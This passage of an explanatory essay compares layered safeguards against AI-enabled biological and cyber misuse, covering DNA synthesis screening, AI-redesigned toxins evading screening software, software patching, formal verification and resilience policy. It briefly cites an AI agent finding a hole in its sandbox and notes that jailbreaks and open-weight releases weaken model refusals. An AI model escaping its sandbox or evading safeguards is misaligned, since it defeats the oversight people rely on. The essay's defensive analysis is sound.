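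2. **Customer checks.** The supplier confirms who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated research purpose is plausible.
3. **Review.** Staff look at flagged orders and decide whether to fill them, ask questions or refuse.

Someone also has to decide which sequences belong in the database. Governments keep databases of regulated pathogens and toxins, but Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* notes that these aren't organised by sequence. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has been compiling a shared database. In 2025 it set up a separate body to work with outside experts on a list of sequences that screening systems should catch.

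Suppliers need to check customers because a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist might order the same piece of a virus. But these checks don't always add a separate layer of protection. Guidance from ASPR, the emergency preparedness arm of the US health department, recommends that suppliers verify the legitimacy of everyone who receives a sequence of concern. If a supplier investigates customers only after its software flags an order, a dangerous sequence that the software misses also avoids the customer check. Investigating every customer provides some protection even when the software misses the sequence.

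Real attacks seem to be extremely rare. James Diggans, who runs policy and biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, said at a press briefing that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Analysts therefore have too few real attacks to estimate how often screening fails when one occurs, and have to rely on tests.

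### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry about AI tools that design proteins. These tools can take a known protein and propose a different chain of amino acids that should fold into the same shape. Microsoft compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, asked whether someone could use freely available tools to paraphrase a toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it and, if so, whether the software's makers could fix the problem.

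Researchers started with ricin, a highly potent toxin, and generated thousands of variants on a computer. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, helped them test how many of the variants the suppliers' screening would flag. Ticong (2025) reported in *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that up to 100 per cent of the variants escaped screening.

The researchers kept this result confidential and brought in more specialists, including some from organisations that make screening software. They followed a practice from cybersecurity, where people who find a serious flaw often tell those who can fix it before telling the public. The larger group then tested several screening tools on about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, including toxins and proteins that help viruses infect people. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against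 generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Science* after the toolmakers had updated their software.

| What the software had to recognise | Result |
|---|---|
| Ricin variants, in the first test at two suppliers | Up to 100% missed |
| The 72 harmful proteins in their original forms | Nearly all flagged |
| Redesigned proteins, before the update | Varied by tool; one missed more than 75% |
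| Redesigned proteins judged likelier to work, after the update | 97% flagged, on average |

The figure for the worst tool comes from *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story in *Science*. In an earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues state that not all the tools could reliably detect redesigned sequences, which implies that some could.

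Subtracting one of the last two rows from the other would be misleading, because the 97 per cent covers only designs that computer analysis had picked out as more likely to keep the original protein's function. It is sensible to concentrate on these designs, since a redesigned toxin that does nothing is harmless and flagging it wastes a reviewer's time. The figure is also an average over tools, so a supplier with a weaker tool may miss more than 3 per cent of these designs.

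All of this was done on computers and nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been toxic. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, pointed out that getting from a sequence to a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and that many of the designs may be impractical to make. The remaining 3 per cent that the software missed were only predicted to work, and perhaps few or none of them would have. Some designs that the computer judged unlikely to work might also have worked.

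Someone can easily retype a prompt that a filter blocks, but a DNA supplier that had verified a customer's identity would know whom to report after the first flagged order. If the 3 per cent miss rate is taken at face value and applies independently to each design, someone who submitted one redesigned toxin after another would be flagged about 32 times on average before the first success (0.97 ÷ 0.03). The supplier's true odds could be worse, because the designs the software misses may have something in common.

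### Position held and recognition failed

Protein design tools opened a new pathway to dangerous capabilities, but anyone using it would still have had to order the redesigned sequences from a DNA supplier. The supplier's software would have screened every sequence, but it did not identify them as dangerous.

That is why a patch was enough. The team spent ten months on the work and distributed the patch to suppliers around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. Nobody had to find out who had downloaded the design tools or recall them, and many are open source and cannot be recalled.

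The case also shows that screening is only partly resource-bound, because its method of recognising danger had to change. While the team worked, anyone with the same tools could in principle have exploited the weakness, and the main protections were secrecy and the difficulty of making a toxin. Microsoft found the problem before any known attacker did, but the next weakness may not be found this way. Horvitz expects more of them.

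Screening for what a sequence does, rather than what it resembles, would be a more lasting fix. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible for proteins because physics and chemistry allow only a small fraction of the vast number of possible proteins to do anything useful in a cell, and a model could learn those constraints. The paper proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, and moving on to the more complex functions that make a pathogen dangerous.

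The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a different approach, tried by Google DeepMind. SynthID Bio, a proof of concept, puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without degrading their function, so that a supplier can tell where a design came from. The mark helps only with designs from tools that add it, so it is a pathway-bound safeguard, even though suppliers would look for it at a resource-bound checkpoint.

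None of these methods is likely to solve the problem completely. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which presents a free, automated screening system, predicts that advances in protein design will gradually undermine screening, but that screening will keep credible pandemic agents out of wide circulation for many years. These predictions are compatible, partly because a toxin is much simpler to redesign than a virus that has to infect people and spread.

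### The law in late 2026

No American law requires every supplier to screen its orders. Instead, a White House policy, NSTM-6, issued on 5 November 2026, attaches conditions to federal research money. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must run orders through verified screening software, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

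The greatest improvement is that screening will be easier to audit. Under the 2024 framework, funded researchers bought from suppliers who attested to their own compliance (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Customers*, 2024). Under the new policy, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screening tools and suppliers with simulated attacks. An audit of this kind might have caught the missing padlock at the Buncefield fuel depot. However, NIST may not be able to afford this work, because the policy makes its duties subject to available funding.

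A bill sponsored by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules.

| | White House policy (NSTM-6) | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | Anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
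| How officials check | NIST tests screening tools and suppliers | Audits, with simulated attacks at random intervals |
| Penalty | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion | Damages of up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for an organisation |
| Status | Issued; full effect in October 2027 | Introduced in January 2026; not passed |

Several provisions of the bill are meant to help suppliers recognize dangerous orders. The Commerce Department would maintain a list of sequences of concern, with a fast procedure for adding new ones provisionally, and would have to review its rules at least every two years. Suppliers could share information, without exposing their customers' secrets, to detect a suspicious order split among several companies. NIST would work on models that predict a sequence's function. To limit the burden on honest customers, suppliers could offer universities and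 other established institutions a faster review, and the rules would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks.

The bill has made little progress. It was introduced on 29 January, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A companion effort in the House, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) lists no further activity. In mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was urging the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce a new version.

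Progress has been slow for an idea with few declared opponents. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole US market. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed S. 3741 and said many leading firms already meet the standards it would set. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) covered a June letter in which researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. The cost also appears modest. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that estimated about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, though any such figure depends heavily on a guess about how often someone would attempt an attack.

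### Orders that nobody has to screen

The White House policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both public and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. Those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they can undercut competitors that do.

Suppliers abroad are another gap. Britain has issued guidance for suppliers and customers, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to follow them. S. 3741 would take this approach by covering anyone who sells to people in the United States, but it would not affect companies that sell only elsewhere.

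Even if most companies screen orders, buyers can go to those that don't. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 goals of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio: more than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or the machines that make it should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent of companies screened and 90 per cent of those caught a dangerous order, a buyer who picked a company at random would be stopped 72 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9), but one who knew which companies didn't screen would never be stopped.

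One of Sentinel Bio's goals is "strategic ambiguity", meaning policies and disclosures that leave would-be attackers unsure which providers might let an order through. This is hard to combine with certification, because funded laboratories must be able to find out which suppliers they may use. A law that applied to every supplier would remove the conflict, and this may be the best argument for such a law.

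DNA made on benchtop synthesisers, machines in the customer's own laboratory, is harder to screen because there is no outside supplier, which is where screening normally happens. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes companies already selling equipment that can turn an AI-generated design into a protein with no gatekeeper.

Under the White House policy, a certified machine must itself refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. S. 3741 mentions benchtop machines only in its definition of a provider, so Commerce would have to decide what a machine must do after it is sold.

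The new US policy doesn't cover older DNA synthesis machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised this problem in *Science*'s coverage, which *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in use but doesn't oblige them to. Gronvall also warned that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Most, but not all, of the worrying pathways therefore need synthetic DNA.

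### The case for physical checkpoints

Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and open-weight releases weaken the safeguards on models, which gives supporters of screening a strong argument. If causing an epidemic still takes synthetic DNA, specialised equipment and controlled materials, a government can restrict access to them without knowing which model an attacker used, whether its weights were public or how well its developer had trained it to refuse.

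Physical checkpoints also leave most people free to use capable models. A biologist doesn't lose access to a useful tool because of what a stranger might do with it, and no company or official has to choose who gets the best model. There is also more time to intervene, because biological work takes much longer than the hour or so OpenAI's agent needed to find a hole in its sandbox, and it leaves a trail of orders, deliveries and invoices.

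The argument supports depending less on model safeguards, but it doesn't make them unnecessary. Screening that misses 3 per cent of dangerous orders lets through 3 out of 100. If better models enabled ten times as many people to place such orders, the same screening would let through 30 out of 1,000. Better models might also produce designs that are harder to recognise.

The main objection to screening is that DNA synthesis may not stay where governments can watch it. Screening works well when a few companies do something difficult for everyone else. If laboratories could make long stretches of DNA cheaply and quickly themselves, officials would have to guard a great many machines, each controlled by the person the safeguard is meant to restrain. That person could work in private on removing a check built into the machine, much as someone who downloads a model can work on removing its trained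 refusals. Hardware may be harder to alter than model weights, but a government that wanted to be sure the checks were intact would need to inspect ordinary laboratories, which is far more intrusive than asking a few companies to check their orders.

How soon this could happen depends on how quickly benchtop machines improve and how many manufacturers build in checks while they still have few customers. The possibility is a better reason to hurry than to give up on screening, because a rule for new machines doesn't cover those already sold. S. 3741 calls screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader strategy. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Science* that the November policy would make DNA harder to misuse and that he hoped it would push companies to screen all their customers. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one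 tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural or deliberate pandemic.

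## Limiting the harm whatever its cause

Vaccines and well-prepared hospitals would reduce the harm from a pandemic whether or not anyone had ordered DNA to start it. Similarly, a company can restore its files from backups after a cyberattack without knowing whether the intruder used an AI agent or a stolen password. These outcome-bound safeguards still largely work when a new pathway to dangerous capabilities appears, but they can be useless if they arrive too late. A vaccine does little for people who have already had the disease, and a software patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was installed.

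### The race to install a patch

A software flaw passes through several hands before it stops being dangerous. Someone finds it and tells the maintainer, the person or team that looks after the program. The maintainer confirms the flaw, writes a correction (the patch) and publishes it. Then everyone who runs the program has to install the patch, and only this last step protects anybody. For each computer, the condition is

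time to find, fix and install < time until an attacker uses the flaw

In October 2026 this race took place across much of the web, over a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs some 70 per cent of websites. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, were more than a decade old. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had found them in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at Calif used AI to help build working attacks and told the PHP Foundation.

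- **17 October.** Attackers made their first known attempts, four days before a patch existed, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
- **20 October.** PHP's maintainers warned users to get ready to update.
- **21 October.** The maintainers published the patches, and mass attacks began soon afterwards. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, describes urgent warnings from dozens of government agencies and stopgap protection from the internet company Cloudflare for some of its customers.
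- **28 October.** Attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported.

By 30 October, Whittaker judged that website owners had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. Attackers were using AI to write various new tools, but defenders didn't have to study each one, because the patch fixed the flaws they all exploited.

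Many servers run old versions of PHP that the project no longer updates. Their owners had to upgrade, take the site offline or rely on stopgap protection such as Cloudflare's. Taking the site offline stops every attack, but visitors can't use it. Stopgap protection keeps the site running, but if it works by inspecting traffic, it has to recognise an attack, much as a prompt filter does.

Leaving the bugs unfixed in 2024 was reasonable given what people could do with them then. Two years later the code was the same, but the skill available to exploit it had improved. A maintainer who labels a bug "can't be exploited" is predicting what future tools will be able to do, and AI has made such predictions less reliable.

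### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

The public catalogue of software flaws gives each one a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI.

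Attackers have exploited about 1.4 per cent of the flaws, which would be roughly 1,400, and VulnCheck says this share has remained stable. The percentage needs some caution because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which adds entries without adding attacks, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock. Google, which uses a narrower count, found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). On an annual basis, that is an increase of about two-thirds.

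No security team can install 100,000 patches, and none needs to, because most are for software it doesn't use. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises teams to consider not only severity scores but also whether attackers are using a flaw, whether the affected machine is exposed and what the business would lose. This is sensible, but information about attacks can arrive late. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy copies of a medical records program that an estimated 100,000 providers use. Attacks on the decoys began within 24 hours of flaws in the program getting CVE numbers on 8 November. By 4 December, the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities still listed none of those flaws, so a clinic that relied on it would have had no reason to hurry.

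Publishing a flaw also helps attackers find it. Google suggests that they may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch and work out what changed. In February an AI research agent found a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Poireault's magazine reported in October. If attackers need four days, an organisation that takes that long is exposed for about 86 days.

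Anthropic's Project Glasswing has found flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them. The company publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone can read and reuse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's count of the valid entries on 2 November, leaving out duplicates and withdrawn reports:

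| Status in the ledger | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the maintainer | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Total | 5,276 |

Only about 4 per cent of these flaws had a recorded fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that in the eight weeks before that count, Anthropic's total of possible flaws rose by 11,813 and its total of fixes rose by 15.

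The ledger probably understates what the project has achieved. VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the ledger also leaves out vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of its findings are real, because many turned out to be duplicates, but a duplicate can still be a real flaw. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the figure means that 6,009 of 6,376 externally reviewed candidates were valid. Reviewers checked only about a sixth of all the candidates, and a smaller share of the rest may be valid. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and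 found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

Anthropic says it doesn't have enough people to check the findings. It has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them, so the checking falls to people who are often volunteers. Finding a flaw doesn't alone count as protection in a layers-of-protection analysis, because a server is just as vulnerable while the report awaits action.

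So far the backlog has not led to a corresponding wave of attacks. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 entries. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that AI was helping researchers find flaws more than it was helping attackers exploit them.

That balance could change because AI makes small targets worth attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that skilled labour used to be so scarce that criminals saved tailored attacks for valuable victims. If an agent's attempt costs $1 and succeeds once in a thousand times (invented figures), attacking victims worth $5,000 each is profitable. Many such victims are small organisations with nobody in charge of updates. The paper proposes that defenders build attacking agents, confined to closed test environments, to find the flaws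 before criminals do. This would help with software that nobody has examined, but judging by Anthropic's ledger, finding flaws no longer seems to be the main bottleneck.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

Testers run a program on some inputs and check that nothing goes wrong. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule on every input the proof covers:

for every input x up to size N, program P never breaks rule R

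An attacker exploits a program by feeding it an input that makes it misbehave. If the proof holds, no input up to that size can break the rule, not even one that nobody has thought of yet, so the defender doesn't need a list of attacks.

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases it first had to fix bugs, a few of which had gone unnoticed for years. Software checks every step of these proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The proofs are about the compiled code that a computer runs, so they also cover mistakes introduced in translating the source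 code into that form.

One of the proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash by reading or writing memory they shouldn't touch. The proof assumes that the program runs a single sequence of instructions at a time and that the input stays below a set size. It doesn't cover other programs that use the library incorrectly, or faults in the chip.

A proof is also limited to the rules someone chose to check. An online shop's software can be free of memory errors and still let a customer claim the same refund twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them because nothing crashes. Somebody has to write down "one refund per purchase" before anyone can prove that the software follows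 it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the right rules and assumptions.

An analyst could therefore assume that a proof is very unlikely to fail against memory errors that meet its conditions, but that it offers no protection against a logic bug. Within those conditions, the proof protects against more than a patch does because it rules out a whole class of flaws before anyone finds one. This is close to Kletz's idea of removing the hazard.

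### Recovering from a break-in

Some attackers will get in anyway. Staff then have to notice the intruder, disconnect the affected machines, close the way in, restore clean copies of the data and check them before reconnecting. The first two steps have to happen before the intruder reaches anything the organisation must not lose, including the backups.

Suppose a hospital copies its records every night and keeps each copy for 14 days. An intruder who has been in the system for 20 days then scrambles the live records. Every surviving copy was made after the break-in and may contain the intruder's software, so restoring one could let the intruder back in. If the hospital kept copies for 60 days, it would have a clean one, but restoring it would lose almost three weeks of records unless the hospital could also recover newer data safely. The backups are also exposed to a common-cause failure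 if the same administrator's password opens both them and the live system, because an intruder with that password can destroy both.

A hospital can test its backups by restoring them in a drill and timing how long it takes. If restoring them takes four days, staff need a way to treat patients using paper records for that long. Backups don't undo the theft of records, because the thief still has a copy.

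Organisations that depend on AI also need to rehearse working without it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can protect against the risks. If an attack disables an AI service that a power company's recovery plan needs, the company can't carry out the plan.

### From the first patients to a contained outbreak

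The first sign of an outbreak may be several patients with the same unusual illness, or an unfamiliar virus in a city's sewage. By then, the disease has usually been spreading for some time. If infections start with one person and double every 5 days, there are 256 after 40 days and 16,384 after 70, so health workers who detect the outbreak a month later have 64 times as many people to find.

The response then goes through several steps, some of which overlap:

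1. A laboratory identifies the cause and shares its genetic sequence, so that others can make tests.
2. Health workers isolate patients, trace their contacts and put on protective equipment.
3. Doctors try existing drugs.
4. Companies develop a vaccine, test it and make enough doses.

An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. If the average starts at 3, protective equipment that prevents half of infections lowers it to 1.5. Isolation that prevents 40 per cent of the remainder lowers it to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. If the average starts at 6, the same measures lower it only to 1.8, and the outbreak keeps growing.

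Vaccines come last because they take longest. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December, which was exceptionally fast. The more slowly a disease spreads in the first weeks, the more people a vaccine can still protect. Suppose a future vaccine took only 100 days after infections reached 256. If infections kept doubling every 5 days, the total would reach 268 million before the first dose. If masks and isolation stretched the doubling time to 25 days, it would be about 4,100.

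| Countermeasure | Does it depend on knowing the pathogen? | What has to happen in time |
|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Partly; a test for known viruses can miss a new one | Somebody acts on the signal while most contacts are still traceable |
| Masks and respirators | No, if the disease spreads through the air | Stocks reach hospitals before their staff fall ill |
| Isolation | No, if people can tell who is infected | Patients stay apart before they infect others |
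| Broad-spectrum antiviral drugs | Partly; each works on some groups of viruses | Patients get the drug early in the illness |
| Vaccines | Yes, in most cases | Doses arrive while most people are still uninfected |

Like the filter, surveillance involves a trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool from the medical records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Frequent false alerts may also teach staff to ignore real ones.

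Cyber and biological defences can also fail together. Hospitals rely partly on electronic records to report unusual illnesses, so an attack on records software during an outbreak would slow both treatment and reporting, which is the first step of the response.

### Nonproliferation or resilience

Both sides of the dispute over how much to rely on such measures largely agree that some people would carry out a mass-casualty attack if they could, that advanced AI may make one easier, and that society is not ready for it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI executive, conclude that dangerous capabilities must be kept from such people. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner summarises their strategy as tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models.

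There is a good case for nonproliferation. A single successful attack could kill thousands or even millions of people, and a vaccination campaign can't help those who die before it reaches them. Nonproliferation also depends mainly on a few chipmakers and AI developers, while resilience depends on every clinic and water company doing its part.

Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts the danger but thinks indefinite nonproliferation would fail. A policy can target the most advanced models, which always need enormous computing power, or a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Preventing misuse means controlling the fixed capability, but the computing power it requires keeps falling, which also makes computing thresholds go out of date. Controls would therefore become more intrusive and less effective over time. Toner compares this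 to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to take an interest in anyone with a large enough plot of land.

As an alternative, Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between when we know a capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. In cybersecurity, governments could help infrastructure operators rework their defences, get new defensive tools into common software and plan for economy-wide recovery. In biology, they could stockpile protective equipment, expand surveillance and build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

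Whether this can work depends on a comparison:

time needed to build the defence < time from a clear forecast to wide availability

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. That is long enough to install a software patch but not to build a vaccine factory. Work on slow defences therefore has to start when a dangerous capability is forecast, before any company releases a model that has it. In biology, the warning came some time ago. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

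Toner also supports limited nonproliferation to lengthen the buffer, including a delay before developers openly release new capabilities. Many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which is close to Toner's position. The remaining disagreement is whether to plan for when the controls stop working.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and call resilience the "most neglected component" of a broad portfolio of defences. They also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI capabilities, which limits how fast AI can transform society. Defenders are slowed too, because a hospital needs a budget, a supplier and scheduled downtime to replace its old servers, whereas a criminal can try a new tool without any of these.

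The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for resilience over restrictions on what companies may release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. One likely reason is that voters can see a minister announce a ban more easily than they can see resilience succeed. Few would notice, for example, that a stockpile of masks had kept an outbreak small.

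Cybersecurity offers some evidence for each side. Website owners responded to PHP2Shell within days because the danger was obvious and the remedy was a single update. Thousands of less urgent flaws in Anthropic's ledger have remained unresolved for weeks or months. Resilience seems to work much faster when many people have to do one simple thing than when a few people have to do thousands of different things. Access controls are most useful in the second situation because they give those few people more time.

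### Harms that outrun the response

Toner concedes that the buffer might be too short. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, and Toner is pessimistic about how society would cope. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Toner's argument doesn't extend to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long adapted to dangerous tools but have never faced machines more capable than themselves.

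Other harms are irreversible however slowly they arrive. Nobody can recall stolen medical records or a virus that has spread to every continent. For these, safeguards on the right of the bow-tie can limit how many people suffer but can't undo the harm, so the barriers before the top event matter more. Where recovery is possible, as with scrambled files, a tested backup can make up for many failures in earlier safeguards.

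Many countermeasures, like most vaccines, are also specific to known threats. Broader ones still have limits. For example, respirators don't stop a disease that spreads through food, and backups don't stop secrets from being stolen. Toner recommends investing in broader medical defences, such as a universal flu vaccine, which would protect against flu strains that don't exist yet but not against a coronavirus.

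## Calculating the risk that remains when a new pathway opens

Governments have limited money for safeguards such as respirators, and developers have limited engineering time for safeguards such as new filters and tighter limits on agents. To choose between such different safeguards, people need a common scale. The layers-of-protection formula, which multiplies the frequency of one cause by the failure probability of each layer, can provide one if it is extended to cover several pathways at once.

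### Adding up the pathways

For each pathway, the analyst multiplies the number of attempts a year by every safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) on that pathway, then adds up the results:

expected successes a year = Σ (attempts on pathway k × PFD₁ₖ × PFD₂ₖ × … × PFDₙₖ)

Here Σ means "add up over every pathway k", and PFD₁ₖ is the chance that safeguard 1 fails on pathway k. If a pathway bypasses a safeguard, that safeguard's failure probability there is 1. Chambers did the same for the fuel tank, setting the alarm's failure probability to 1 wherever a stuck gauge would silence it and adding up the results for the five causes.

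Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a slightly different formula for an attacker who can try several routes in one attempt. The chance that at least one route works is

1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ)

If two independent routes each work half the time, the chance that at least one works is 75 per cent, whereas adding their chances would give 100. When the chances are small, adding them gives nearly the same result.

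Murray and colleagues, who work mostly at the research organisation SaferAI, explain that a model of this kind would normally include a "leak" term for pathways that nobody has modelled. They set it to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that it matters. A cause missing from a bow-tie diagram likewise adds nothing to the total risk. An analyst can't list an unknown pathway, but can add a hypothetical one and see how much the total rises.

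### Two sets of safeguards

Every figure in this comparison is invented. Suppose people make 100 attempts a year to start an epidemic with an AI model's help, and every attempt would succeed if no safeguard stopped it. Set A has a prompt filter, trained refusals and an output filter, all pathway-bound. Set B has only the prompt filter on the model, but adds DNA-order screening (resource-bound) and medical countermeasures (outcome-bound). Now suppose 20 of the 100 attempts move to a new pathway that bypasses every pathway-bound layer, such as a downloaded model without refusals.

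| Illustrative figures | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each layer fails | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Successes a year, known pathway only | 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 | 100 × 0.006 = 0.6 |
| Successes a year after 20 attempts move | 80 × 0.001 + 20 × 1 = 20.08 | 80 × 0.006 + 20 × 0.06 = 1.68 |

Set A's risk is one-sixth of set B's before the new pathway opens and twelve times set B's afterward. Almost all of set A's risk then comes from the 20 attempts that face no safeguard.

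Adding more filters would barely lower set A's total. A fourth pathway-bound layer that failed 1 time in 10 would lower it from 20.08 to 20.008. Medical countermeasures would lower it to about 6, even if they failed 3 times in 10.

Many real attempts would fail for lack of skill or equipment, regardless of the safeguards. If half failed this way on both pathways, every total would halve and the comparison would not change. Treating medical countermeasures as either working or failing is a bigger simplification. Vaccines and isolation usually make an epidemic smaller, so a fuller calculation would multiply each term by the size of the harm, as Murray and colleagues do with damage in dollars.

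### How long the pathway stays open

A developer that learns of a new pathway can try to close it. Suppose that a patch works completely and sends the 20 attempts back to the known pathway. If the new pathway is open for d days, the totals for the year are

set A = 0.1 + 19.98 × d ÷ 365

set B = 0.6 + 1.08 × d ÷ 365

The totals are equal when d = 365 × 0.5 ÷ 18.9, or about 9.7 days. Set A is therefore still better than set B over the year unless the pathway stays open for more than about 10 days.

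That allowance covers the whole year, so if four such pathways open in turn, the developer has to close each within about two and a half days. The developer would have longer if fewer people found the new pathway. With only 2 attempts moving to it instead of 20, the break-even time is 97 days. This supports keeping a weakness confidential while somebody fixes it, as Microsoft did with DNA screening, though secrecy is less useful against people who find the weakness themselves.

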